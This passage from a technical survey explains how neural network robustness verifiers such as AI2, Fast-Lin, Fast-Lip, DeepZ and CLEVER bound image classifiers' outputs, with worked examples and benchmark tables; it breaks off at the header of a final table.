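A box keeps one interval per coordinate. The smallest box around the points is $0 \le x_1 \le 2$, $1 \le x_2 \le 3$. Interval arithmetic bounds $y_1$ from below by combining the smallest $2x_1$ with the largest $x_2$, which gives $0 - 3 = -3$, and from above by combining the largest $2x_1$ with the smallest $x_2$, which gives $4 - 1 = 3$. The lower bound is attained at the corner $(0,3)$, which is not one of the four points, and the proof fails.

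A zonotope writes each coordinate as a centre plus multiples of noise variables, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. The one in the example is

$$x_1 = 1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2, \qquad x_2 = 2 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_3.$$

Both coordinates contain $e_1$, so they tend to rise and fall together. The shape is the box with the corners $(0,3)$ and $(2,1)$ cut off. Substituting the two expressions into $y_1$ gives $0.5e_1 + e_2 - 0.5e_3$. The extremes of an expression like this are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Here they are −2 and 2, which is just enough for the proof.

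A polyhedron is any convex region with flat faces, described by a list of linear inequalities. Four inequalities describe the quadrilateral with the four points as its corners:

$$x_2 \le 2x_1 + 1, \qquad x_2 \le 4 - x_1, \qquad x_2 \ge 1, \qquad x_2 \ge x_1.$$

A linear function takes its extremes at corners, so the range of $y_1$ is exactly −1 to 2.

| Domain | Area of the shape | Points with integer coordinates | Range found for $y_1$ |
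|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 4 | 9 | −3 to 3 |
| Zonotope | 3 | 7 | −2 to 2 |
| Polyhedron | 2 | 5 | −1 to 2 |

Even the polyhedron contains a spurious integer point, $(1,2)$, because a convex shape includes everything between the points it encloses. The zonotope also contains $(0,2)$ and $(2,3)$. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) reuses this example for a variant of the theory that tracks the probability of each value. This variant describes the average case and no longer guarantees anything about the worst case.

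The more precise domains require more memory and computation. A box needs two numbers per neuron. A zonotope needs a coefficient for each noise variable that affects the neuron, but finding the neuron's range still takes only one addition per coefficient. Albarghouthi notes that finding the range of a single coordinate of a polyhedron requires solving a linear program.

All three domains represent an $\ell_\infty$ ball exactly, but they can only approximate an $\ell_2$ ball because it is round. The $\ell_2$ ball has a smallest enclosing box but no smallest enclosing polyhedron, because adding faces can always tighten the fit.

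### AI2's algorithm

AI2 first rewrites the network as what Gehr and colleagues call conditional affine transformations. Each is an affine map $Wx + b$, a list of cases with a separate function for each, or a composition of simpler transformations of this kind. A case may require an entry of $x$ to be negative or non-negative, or one entry to be at least as large as another.

A ReLU layer fits this format if the network applies the ReLU to one entry at a time. For entry $i$,

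$$\text{ReLU}_i(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x_i \ge 0, \\ I_{i \leftarrow 0}\, x & \text{if } x_i < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $I_{i \leftarrow 0}$ is the identity matrix with row $i$ replaced by zeros. Multiplying by it sets $x_i$ to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged.

Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter of weights across an image, are also affine maps followed by ReLUs. A 2 × 2 filter fits into a 4 × 4 image at nine positions, so the layer's matrix has nine rows, one per position, and sixteen columns, one per pixel. Each row has the same four filter weights in the columns for the pixels the filter covers, and zeros elsewhere.

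A max pooling layer divides an image into small windows and keeps the largest value in each. AI2 reorders the entries so that each window's values are adjacent, then processes the windows one at a time. A window of four values has four cases, one for each value that could be the largest. In each case, AI2 applies a matrix that keeps that value and removes the other three.

The domain must provide three operations. The first applies an affine map to a shape. The second, the meet $\sqcap$, intersects a shape with linear inequalities. The third, the join $\sqcup$, encloses two shapes in one. Each operation may return a shape larger than the exact result, but that shape must contain the exact result. The algorithm uses these operations as follows.

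1. Enclose the set of allowed inputs in a shape $a$.
2. At each layer, apply the layer's weights and biases to $a$.
3. For each neuron $i$ in the layer, cut the shape at zero, set $x_i$ to zero in the negative half, and merge the halves:

$$a \leftarrow \big(a \sqcap (x_i \ge 0)\big) \ \sqcup\ I_{i \leftarrow 0}\big(a \sqcap (x_i < 0)\big).$$

4. At a max pooling layer, do the same with one case for each possible position of the largest value.
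5. After the last layer, intersect the shape with the inequality "rival $j$ scores higher than the correct class". If the intersection is empty for every rival $j$, the network is robust on the whole input set.

If a neuron is stable and the shape is precise enough to show it, one of the two halves in step 3 is empty. The merge then returns the other half unchanged, so the step loses no precision. The loss comes from unstable neurons.

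According to Gehr and colleagues, polyhedra allow exact affine maps and cuts, and merging produces the convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing both halves. Zonotopes also allow exact affine maps, but cutting and merging are approximate because the exact result may not be a zonotope. With boxes, even the affine step is imprecise, as the range of $y_1$ showed.

Noise variables shared between the scores help in the final check. Albarghouthi gives the example of two scores, $2 + e_1$ and $4 + e_1 + e_2$. Their ranges, 1 to 3 and 2 to 6, overlap, so comparing the ranges can't show which score is higher. Subtracting the first score from the second leaves $2 + e_2$, which is at least 1, so the second score is always higher.

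### A two-dimensional run

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a small network that applies the function from the four-point example, then applies a ReLU to each coordinate. The network has two classes, and the aim is to prove that it assigns all four inputs to class 2, meaning $y_2 \ge y_1$. The starting shape is the zonotope above. All noise variables range from −1 to 1, except where the table gives a smaller range for $e_2$.

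| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Range of $e_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_2$ | $2 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_3$ | −1 to 1 |
| Apply the matrix | $0.5e_1 + e_2 - 0.5e_3$ | $2 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_3$ | −1 to 1 |
| Cut: half with $x_1 \ge 0$ | $0.5e_1 + e_2 - 0.5e_3$ | $2 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_3$ | 0 to 1 |
| Cut: half with $x_1 < 0$ | $0.5e_1 + e_2 - 0.5e_3$ | $2 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_3$ | −1 to 0 |
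| Set $x_1$ to zero in that half | $0$ | $2 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_3$ | not used |
| Merge the halves | $0.5e_1 + e_2 - 0.5e_3$ | $2 + 0.5e_1 + 0.5e_3$ | 0 to 1 |

The cut shrinks the range of a noise variable, but it is only approximate. In the half that should have $x_1 \ge 0$, $x_1$ can still be as low as −1.

The cut keeps every point that belongs in the non-negative half, even though it excludes some of the noise values that produce those points. For example, the noise values $(1, -1, -1)$ give the point $(0, 2)$, which belongs in that half, but the cut excludes them because $e_2 = -1$. The noise values $(0, 0, 0)$ give the same point and remain in range. Soundness depends only on which points the shape contains.

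Setting $x_1$ to zero flattens the other half into the line segment from $(0,1)$ to $(0,3)$. That segment already lies inside the first half, so the merge adds no points. The second coordinate is between 1 and 3, so its neuron is on and its ReLU changes nothing either.

In the final shape, $y_2 - y_1 = 2 - e_2 + e_3$. Since $e_2$ is at most 1 and $e_3$ is at least −1, this difference is never negative, which completes the proof. It can be zero even without the approximation, because the input $(2,2)$ gives both classes a score of 2. Gehr and colleagues count the tie as class 2, but it would not count as class 2 under a strict definition of robustness.

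The zonotope contains points where $y_1 < 0$, although a ReLU output is never negative. The other two domains give the following bounds for the same network.

| Domain | Lower bound on $y_1$ | Lower bound on $y_2 - y_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 0 | −2 |
| Zonotope | −1 | 0 |
| Polyhedra | 0 | 0 |
| True minimum | 0 | 0 |

The box proves the property that the zonotope fails to prove, but it cannot prove the classification. A richer domain is therefore not better for every property when a network contains ReLUs. The difference between two scores matters most for classification, and a box discards the information needed to bound that difference tightly.

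### Keeping several zonotopes

Merging the two halves of a cut adds more spurious points than any other step, and AI2 can postpone it by storing a set of zonotopes. Each cut may then double the number of zonotopes, so without a limit the number could grow as fast as in an exact search. AI2 therefore limits each set to $N$ zonotopes. When a set exceeds this limit, AI2 repeatedly merges the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. Gehr and colleagues tested limits from 2 to 128, and the running time grew only polynomially with $N$.

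Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give a network on which two zonotopes succeed where one fails. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, its hidden neurons output

$$r_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - 3x_2 + 1), \qquad r_2 = \max(0,\ 3x_2 + 1),$$

and the margin works out as $4.2 - 2r_1 - 0.1r_2$. The true minimum of the margin is 0.1, at the input $(1, 0)$, where $r_1 = 2$ and $r_2 = 1$.

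Only the first neuron is unstable. When it is off, $r_1$ is zero and $r_2$ can be as high as 4. When it is on, $r_1$ reaches 2 only where $r_2$ is 1. A single zonotope around both cases also contains the point $r_1 = r_2 = 2$, where the margin is zero. No input produces this point, but the proof fails because the zonotope contains it. If each case has its own zonotope, every point in both zonotopes has a positive margin.

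### The box bound on the two-neuron example

The two-neuron example has hidden inputs $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$ and the margin $1 - \max(0,a) - \max(0,b)$. Around $(0,0)$, its minimum distortion is $r_0 = 1/2$. With the box domain and an $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$, AI2's steps give:

$$x_1, x_2 \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon] \ \Rightarrow\ a, b \in [-2\epsilon, 2\epsilon] \ \Rightarrow\ \max(0,a), \max(0,b) \in [0, 2\epsilon].$$

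The rival's score then lies between 0 and $4\epsilon$, so the margin is at least $1 - 4\epsilon$. This is positive when $\epsilon < 1/4$, so the certified lower bound is $1/4$, half of $r_0$. At radius 0.3, the box includes a rival score of 1.2, although no input in the ball produces a score above 0.6.

Szegedy and colleagues' product of operator norms gave the same $1/4$. In general, the box does at least as well as that product because it uses each neuron's actual weights instead of the largest row sum in the layer, and because it accounts for which neurons are off.

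Polyhedra recover the full $1/2$. The possible pairs $(a, b)$ form a diamond with corners $2\epsilon$ from the centre along each axis. Cutting it at $a = 0$, flattening the negative half and taking the convex hull gives a triangle with corners $(2\epsilon, 0)$, $(0, 2\epsilon)$ and $(0, -2\epsilon)$. Repeating this for $b$ gives a triangle with corners $(0, 0)$, $(2\epsilon, 0)$ and $(0, 2\epsilon)$. The two outputs therefore sum to at most $2\epsilon$, which is the true maximum.

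The result for a zonotope depends on the implementation, because cutting a diamond in half leaves a triangle, and a triangle has several possible enclosing zonotopes but no single smallest one. DeepZ, which appeared later in 2018, replaced the cut and the merge with one fixed formula.

### Results on image classifiers

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on MNIST and on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For each dataset they trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones. The smallest fully connected network had 3 layers of 20 neurons, and the largest, written 9 × 200, had 9 layers of 200. The convolutional networks had up to 53,000 neurons.

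The input sets modelled brightening and were not $\ell_\infty$ balls. Every pixel with a value of at least $1 - \delta$ could take any value from its original one to 1, the maximum, and all other pixels stayed the same. With $\delta = 0.2$, in an image with the three pixels 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, the first stays fixed and the other two can each rise to any value up to 1. The pixels change independently, so the set includes images with only one part brightened, as partial shade might cause.

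These sets are still too large to test one image at a time. In one picture of an 8, 84 pixels could change at $\delta = 0.085$, which allows more than $10^{1154}$ different images at ordinary computer precision. AI2 proved in a single run that a convolutional network classifies all of them as an 8.

Gehr and colleagues chose 10 images from each dataset and six values of $\delta$: 0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085. This gave 60 properties per dataset for each network. On the 9 × 200 networks, the choice of domain made a large difference.

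| Network | Proved with boxes | Proved with one zonotope |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 11 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 × 200 | 25 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

On the convolutional MNIST network, boxes proved none of the properties at $\delta = 0.025$ or above, while a zonotope proved 80% of them at both 0.025 and 0.045. The gap was smaller on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, and at the two largest values of $\delta$ both domains proved the same properties. Each run took at most a minute and a half on the MNIST network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 network. Polyhedra were too slow to use, taking several days even on the smallest networks.

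The AI2 paper compared AI2 with Reluplex on the fully connected MNIST networks, with a time limit of one hour per property. On networks with up to 600 neurons, Reluplex usually finished within a few minutes, and the two systems proved roughly the same properties. AI2 proved slightly more because Reluplex crashed on some properties. The results were very different on the two largest networks.

| MNIST network | Proved by AI2 with up to 64 zonotopes | Proved by Reluplex |
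|---|---|---|
| 6 × 200 | 57 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| 9 × 200 | 45 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

When Gehr and colleagues tested Reluplex without the time limit on properties that AI2 had already proved, it often ran for more than 24 hours. But Reluplex found counterexamples to some properties of the 9 × 200 network, which AI2 cannot do. The 15 properties that AI2 left unproved for that network may include false ones as well as true ones that it was too imprecise to prove.

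The benefit of using 64 zonotopes instead of one is harder to judge than the added running time. On the 9 × 200 MNIST network, the total number of properties proved rose only from 43 to 45. Gehr and colleagues also report that the larger set proved more properties at each of the four highest values of $\delta$, which would require a total of at least 47, so the published results are not quite consistent. On the fully connected MNIST networks, a single zonotope took less than 10 seconds per property on average, whereas 64 zonotopes could take a few minutes.

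Anderson and colleagues repeated the test in 2019 on 602 brightening problems. Without access to the original program, they wrote their own version of AI2 from the published description. With a limit of 1,000 seconds of processor time, the version with 64 zonotopes timed out on every problem for their convolutional network. This is consistent with the earlier results, which used only boxes and single zonotopes on convolutional networks and came from a machine with 512 gigabytes of memory instead of 10.5. The timeouts suggest that the more precise setting was practical only for fully connected networks. Anderson and colleagues' own verifier, Charon, which also searches for counterexamples and divides the input region when a proof fails, solved about 60% more problems than AI2 with 64 zonotopes.

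None of the brightening proofs gives a lower bound on $r_0$, because they only cover changes that make already bright pixels brighter. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so the proofs hold them fixed. An attack in the $\ell_\infty$ norm can change every pixel in either direction.

### Comparing defences

Gehr and colleagues also used AI2 to compare three ways of training a network to resist attacks. All three are meant to defend against the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that moves an image $x$ along one direction $\rho$ calculated from the gradient at $x$. The first, GSS, adds a term based on this attack to the training objective. Ensemble also uses attacks calculated on other networks. MMSTV trains on images altered by a stronger, multi-step version of the attack.

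They trained the convolutional MNIST network with each defence and chose 20 images at random. For every image and network, they used six steps of bisection to search for the largest $\delta$ at which AI2 could prove that all points on the line from $x$ to $x + \delta\rho$ belong to the same class. A line is a zonotope with a single noise variable, so AI2 represents it exactly.

| Training | Average verified $\delta$ along the attack line |
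|---|---|
| No defence | 0.026 |
| GSS | 0.031 |
| Ensemble | 0.042 |
| MMSTV | 0.209 |

MMSTV had the highest value on all 20 images. For one image of a 0, the attack at size 0.3 caused the undefended network to classify it as a 9. AI2 proved that the attack does not change the MMSTV network's classification of that image at any size from 0 to 0.3.

The averages hold along one direction only, so they are not certified radii, which are lower bounds on $\ell_\infty$ distortion. The attack typically moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down, so the line runs from the centre of an $\ell_\infty$ ball to one of its corners. For an MNIST image, the ball has $2^{784}$ corners. In the two-neuron example, the margin stays at 1 at any distance from $(0,0)$ in the direction $(-1,-1)$, so a proof along that line would hold at any length, even though $r_0$ is $1/2$.

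An attack tries to choose a dangerous direction, but a single gradient can be misleading. A defence may change the gradient at $x$, and so increase the verified length, without increasing $r_0$, the distance to the nearest misclassified input. The ranking of the defences is therefore evidence about how they perform against this particular attack. AI2 can also start from a whole $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is a single zonotope, but Gehr and colleagues reported no experiments with one.

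## Fast-Lin, Fast-Lip and DeepZ, 2018

AI2 handled an unstable ReLU by splitting a shape at zero, flattening the negative part and merging the two parts, which was slow and added many spurious points. The methods that followed enclose each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Three groups arrived at this approach in different ways, and their methods compute essentially the same bounds.

### The triangle relaxation

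Suppose that an unstable neuron has an input $t$ between $l$ and $u$, and an output $y$. The graph of the ReLU runs flat from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and then rises to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex region that contains this graph is the triangle with those three corners. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, described it with three inequalities:

$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge t, \qquad y \le \frac{u\,(t - l)}{u - l}.$$

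In the triangle relaxation of a ReLU whose input $t$ ranges from −1 to 3, the triangle's upper edge is $y \le 0.75\,(t + 1)$, where $y$ is the output. At $t = 0$ the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows any value up to 0.75.

Ehlers built the triangle into an exact solver called Planet, which used it to rule out groups of cases early. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used the triangle without searching over cases. They replaced every unstable ReLU with its triangle, kept the stable neurons and weight matrices exact, and minimised the margin. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball, all the constraints are linear, so this takes one linear program per rival class. MIPVerify solves the same program at the start of its search, because eliminating the relaxed variable $d$ from its four inequalities leaves exactly the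 triangle.

In the two-neuron example, $a$ and $b$ both range from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$, so the upper edges are $a/2 + \epsilon$ and $b/2 + \epsilon$. The rival's score is the sum of the two outputs, and since $a + b = 2x_1$, it is at most

$$\frac{a + b}{2} + 2\epsilon = x_1 + 2\epsilon \le 3\epsilon.$$

The linear program reaches this value at the input $(\epsilon, 0)$, where its constraints allow each neuron to output $1.5\epsilon$ although the real output is $\epsilon$. The smallest margin is therefore $1 - 3\epsilon$, and the certified bound is $1/3$. This is better than the box's $1/4$ but below the true $1/2$. Polyhedra gave the true value because they enclose $a$ and $b$ jointly, whereas each triangle depends only on the range of its own neuron.

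The program needs $l$ and $u$ for every neuron before it can start, and loose bounds make the triangles large. Ehlers began with interval arithmetic, then minimised and maximised each neuron's value with two linear programs, and repeated the process with the narrower ranges. In a deep network, interval arithmetic alone gives ranges too wide to be useful. Wong and Kolter tried it on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. One output varied only between 1.81 and 1.85, and the relaxation stayed close to that, but interval arithmetic gave a range from −11.68 to 13.47. Solving two linear programs per neuron avoids this, but takes too much computation for networks with thousands of neurons.

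### Fast-Lin

Fast-Lin, the main algorithm in Weng and colleagues' paper on certified robustness, needs no solver. It encloses an unstable ReLU between two lines with the same slope:

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,t \ \le\ \max(0, t)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(t - l).$$

The upper line is the triangle's upper edge. The lower line runs parallel to it through the origin and replaces the triangle's two lower edges. For the range from −1 to 3, the lower line gives −0.75 at $t = -1$, a value no ReLU can output. Together with the limits on $t$, the two lines form a parallelogram with area $-ul$, twice that of the triangle.

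To bound the margin from below, Fast-Lin uses only one of the lines for each neuron. Suppose the margin contains the neuron's output multiplied by a weight $v$. If $v$ is positive, this product is smallest when the output is smallest, so Fast-Lin uses the lower line. If $v$ is negative, it uses the upper line. Both lines contribute the term $v\,t\,u/(u-l)$, and the upper line also adds a negative constant.

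After this substitution the margin is a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and the same step applies to that layer. Let the network have $K$ hidden layers, let $w$ be the row of weights that turns the last of them into the margin, and let $\beta$ be the matching bias. The diagonal matrix $D^{(k)}$ has a 0 for each neuron in layer $k$ that is off, a 1 for each that is on, and $u/(u-l)$ for each unstable one. Working backwards from the margin, Fast-Lin computes

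$$A^{(K)} = w\,D^{(K)}, \qquad A^{(k-1)} = A^{(k)}\,W^{(k)}\,D^{(k-1)},$$

with the identity matrix as $D^{(0)}$. The result is a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin inside the ball:

$$m(x)\ \ge\ A^{(0)}x + \beta + \sum_{k=1}^{K} A^{(k)} b^{(k)} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \sum_{r} A^{(k)}_r\, l^{(k)}_r.$$

The sum over $r$ covers the unstable neurons with a negative $A^{(k)}_r$, which are the ones that use the upper line.

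A linear function has a simple minimum over a ball. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the worst change moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its coefficient, so the function falls by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. In general,

$$\min_{\|x - x_0\|_p \le \epsilon} A^{(0)}x = A^{(0)}x_0 - \epsilon\,\|A^{(0)}\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

The $\ell_q$ norm is the dual norm of $\ell_p$. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms are duals of each other, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual.

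The same formula gives the ranges of the hidden neurons, because the input to each neuron is the output of a smaller network.

1. Choose a radius $\epsilon$.
2. Compute the exact range of each neuron's input in the first hidden layer. For neuron $r$ it is $W^{(1)}_r x_0 + b^{(1)}_r$, plus or minus $\epsilon\,\|W^{(1)}_r\|_q$.
3. For each later layer, use the ranges found so far to bound every neuron's input from below and from above.
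4. Subtract the rival's weights in the last layer from those of the correct class, and bound the resulting margin from below.
5. If the bound is positive, try a larger radius, and otherwise a smaller one. Return the largest radius with a proof.

Subtracting the weights in step 4 gives a tighter bound than bounding the two scores separately, because the terms common to both scores cancel. The equal slopes save time in step 3 because the upper and lower bounds share the matrices $A^{(k)}$, so one set of matrix products is enough for both. The bounds differ only in their constants and in the sign of the dual-norm term.

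In the two-neuron example, both slopes are $1/2$ and both weights in $w$ are −1. This gives $A^{(1)} = (-1/2, -1/2)$ and $A^{(0)} = (-1, 0)$. The bias is 1 and the two upper lines subtract $\epsilon$ each, so the margin is at least $1 - 2\epsilon - \epsilon$. Fast-Lin therefore certifies $1/3$, the same as the linear program. In the $\ell_1$ norm it certifies $1/2$, which is exact. In the $\ell_2$ norm it certifies only 0.414, less than the $1/2$ from the product of operator norms, so Fast-Lin doesn't improve on the older bound for every network and norm.

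Wong and Kolter describe their certificate, which relies on the same lines, as monotone in $\epsilon$, but the slopes change with the radius, so a proof can fail at one radius and succeed at a larger one. Take a network with one input, the starting point 0 and the margin

$$m(x) = 0.28 + \max(0,\ x - 1) - \tfrac{1}{4}x,$$

where the last term comes from a neuron that is always on. At radius 1.5, the unstable neuron's input ranges from −2.5 to 0.5 and the slope is $1/6$. The lower bound on the margin is about −0.012, so the proof fails. At radius 2 the slope is exactly $1/4$, the terms in $x$ cancel, and the bound is 0.03, which is the true minimum.

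### Wong and Kolter's dual method

Every linear program with a minimum has a dual, a second problem whose variables are multipliers for the constraints of the first. Any permitted choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the minimum. In the two-neuron example, the multipliers were all 1, and adding the two upper-edge inequalities and the limit $x_1 \le \epsilon$ proved that the rival's score is at most $3\epsilon$. A verifier with a good formula for the multipliers can therefore skip solving the program.

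Wong and Kolter found that the multipliers pass backwards through the network much as gradients do during training. At each layer, the method multiplies them by the transposed weight matrix. It then sets each neuron's multiplier to zero if the neuron is off and leaves it unchanged if the neuron is on. For an unstable neuron, it scales a positive multiplier by $u/(u-l)$ and a negative one by any number $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

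The number $\alpha$ is the slope of the lower line, which is used when the multiplier is negative. A positive multiplier corresponds to a negative weight and hence to the upper line. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays on or below the ReLU, so any $\alpha$ in that range gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter fixed $\alpha = u/(u-l)$, which makes the two lines parallel, and Weng and colleagues confirmed that the two procedures for computing each layer's bounds are then identical.

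Using equal slopes makes the backward pass linear, because the scaling no longer depends on the multiplier's sign. Wong and Kolter also justify their choice as the largest slope that adds no penalty to the bound, although their theorem allows every slope up to 1 with the same objective. CROWN and DeepPoly, which appeared soon afterwards, dropped the equal slopes to get better bounds.

Salman and colleagues proved that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum under mild conditions, so taking the dual does not in itself loosen the bound. If both methods use the same neuron ranges, Fast-Lin's bound differs from the linear program's only because Fast-Lin fixes the value of $\alpha$. In the two-neuron example both weights are negative, so $\alpha$ does not affect the bound and the two methods agree. Wong and Kolter compared their bound with the exact solution of the linear program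 on MNIST networks. The two were very close on a network trained to have a good bound, but not on random networks or after standard training.

Wong and Kolter found the largest certified radius with Newton's method, which uses the bound's rate of change to estimate where the bound will reach zero. Five or six steps were enough. For a convolutional MNIST network with standard training, the certified radius of the correctly classified images was around 0.007. Finding the ranges took the most computation, since it needs a separate pass for every unstable neuron.

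### DeepZ's parallelogram

Several members of the AI2 team returned to zonotopes later in 2018. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, by Singh, Gehr and colleagues, presents their verifier DeepZ, which replaces the cut and merge with a single formula that changes only the expression for one neuron.

If the neuron's input is the expression $\hat{x}$, a zonotope can represent its output as $\lambda\hat{x}$ plus a constant plus a multiple of a new noise variable. Plotted against the input, the possible outputs form a parallelogram with vertical sides at $l$ and $u$ and two edges of slope $\lambda$. The parallelogram must contain the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$, and Singh and colleagues looked for the slope that minimizes its area.

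For slopes up to $u/(u-l)$, the lower edge passes through the origin and the upper edge must reach the corner $(u, u)$. The vertical distance between them is $(1-\lambda)u$, so the area is

$$(1-\lambda)\,u\,(u-l),$$

which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. For steeper slopes the upper edge must pass through $(l, 0)$, the vertical distance is $-\lambda l$, and the area is

$$-\lambda\,l\,(u-l),$$

which grows with $\lambda$. The minimum is where the two cases meet, at $\lambda = u/(u-l)$. For a range from −1 to 3, a slope of 0 gives an area of 12 and a slope of 1 gives 4, while the best slope, $3/4$, gives 3. With the best slope, half the vertical distance is $-ul/(2(u-l))$, and the output becomes

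$$\hat{y} = \frac{u}{u-l}\,\hat{x} - \frac{ul}{2(u-l)} - \frac{ul}{2(u-l)}\,e_{\text{new}}, \qquad -1 \le e_{\text{new}} \le 1.$$

Setting $e_{\text{new}} = 1$ gives Fast-Lin's upper line, and setting $e_{\text{new}} = -1$ gives its lower line. To compute the lowest possible margin, DeepZ gives each noise variable the sign that lowers the margin most, which amounts to choosing the line by the sign of the weight. The two methods therefore give the same bound on an $\ell_\infty$ ball, apart from rounding, for which DeepZ includes a safeguard. Fast-Lin also handles an $\ell_2$ ball directly, whereas DeepZ has to enclose it in a zonotope.

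Applying the formula takes time linear in the number of noise variables, since it multiplies each existing coefficient by the slope and adds one new coefficient. DeepZ needs only one forward pass, while Fast-Lin updates the matrices for all earlier layers each time it reaches a new one. A larger radius makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds a noise variable, so DeepZ slows down as the radius grows.

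In the two-neuron example, the hidden inputs are $a = \epsilon e_1 + \epsilon e_2$ and $b = \epsilon e_1 - \epsilon e_2$. The slope is $1/2$ and the new coefficient is $\epsilon/2$, so the rival's score is

$$\epsilon + \epsilon e_1 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} e_3 + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} e_4.$$

Its maximum is $3\epsilon$, which again gives $1/3$.

Minimising the area in this plane does not guarantee the best answer to every query. On the small network that Gehr and colleagues used to illustrate AI2, cutting and merging proved that $y_2 - y_1$ is never negative. DeepZ's formula gives a lower bound of −0.5, so it would not prove this. Singh and colleagues considered minimising the volume of the whole zonotope, but judged that it would take too much computation.

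### Fast-Lip and the CLEVER estimate

Fast-Lip, the second algorithm in Weng and colleagues' paper, applies Hein and Andriushchenko's principle to ReLU networks. It computes an upper bound $L$ on the local Lipschitz constant inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$ and certifies the smaller of $m(x_0)/L$ and $\epsilon$. It bounds each entry of the gradient separately to avoid comparing activation patterns.

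It first runs Fast-Lin to find out which neurons are stable. With one hidden layer, the margin's derivative with respect to input $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_k} = \sum_{r\ \text{on}} w_r W^{(1)}_{r,k} + \sum_{r\ \text{unstable}} \Lambda_r\, w_r W^{(1)}_{r,k},$$

where each $\Lambda_r$ is 0 or 1. The first sum is fixed. The second is smallest when only its negative terms count, and largest when only its positive terms do. This gives the largest possible absolute value of each derivative, and the dual norm of the vector of these values is an upper bound on the steepness. In deeper networks, Fast-Lip passes such ranges for the derivatives from layer to layer.

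For the two-neuron example, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ lies between −2 and 0, and the derivative with respect to $x_2$ lies between −1 and 1. The largest absolute values, 2 and 1, sum to 3, so the certified bound in the $\ell_\infty$ norm is again $1/3$. The true Lipschitz constant is 2. Fast-Lip overestimates it by combining the worst cases of different activation patterns, since the first derivative reaches −2 only when both neurons are on, and the second derivative is then zero.

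This error disappears in the $\ell_1$ norm for this network, because the dual norm then takes only the largest entry, and Fast-Lip certifies the exact $1/2$. Weng and colleagues saw a similar advantage on the MNIST network with 20 hidden neurons, where Fast-Lip certified an average of 4.86 in the $\ell_1$ norm, compared with 3.93 for Fast-Lin and 4.68 for the full linear program.

CLEVER, the uncertified score from Weng and colleagues' earlier paper, estimates the same constant instead of bounding it. The program draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball around the image and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. Under a theorem in statistics, the maximum of many independent samples, after suitable rescaling, can approach only three families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull family, has a finite upper end. The program fits a reverse Weibull distribution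 to the 500 maxima and takes its upper end as the local Lipschitz constant.

On the two-neuron example, sampling would do better than any of the certified methods. The gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 2 everywhere except in the quarter of the square where both neurons are off, so a batch would almost certainly contain the true maximum, which gives a radius of $1/2$. CLEVER also runs on networks for ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs, that were far too large for any verifier in 2018. But its scores on them were sometimes higher than the true minimum distortion. For 25% of the images tested on Inception-v3 with the least likely class as the target, the $\ell_2$ score exceeded the size of an adversarial example that an attack had already found. On ResNet-50 and MobileNet, this happened for at most 4% of the images.

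CLEVER's score can also be wrong by a large factor. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, considers a vulnerable network whose input first passes through a staircase function that rounds each pixel in steps of 1/255. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER samples only zero gradients and returns the highest possible score. Replacing the jumps with very narrow ramps makes the function Lipschitz continuous, as CLEVER's theory requires, but random samples still miss the ramps. Each ramp can be built from two ReLUs, so the objection applies to ReLU networks. A certified method would have to account for the possibility that those neurons are active, and would return a tiny but valid bound.

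In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded by using a differentiable approximation of such input transformations to compute gradients. This helps when the evaluator knows about the staircase function. Goodfellow had already acknowledged this, but he was more concerned about numerical effects that flatten gradients without anyone noticing.

### Precision, depth and speed

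Fast-Lin certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0309 on the MNIST network with 20 hidden neurons, where the exact distortion was 0.0777. Weng and colleagues also solved the full triangle linear program, which certified 0.0319. Replacing the triangles with parallel lines therefore lowered the certified radius by only 3%, and almost all of the gap to the exact value comes from the triangles. The reduction was larger in the $\ell_2$ norm, where Fast-Lin certified 0.63 and the linear program 0.92.

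Larger networks with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer gave these average $\ell_\infty$ distances on MNIST.

| Layers, including the output | Fast-Lin | Fast-Lip | Linear program | CLEVER (not certified) | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
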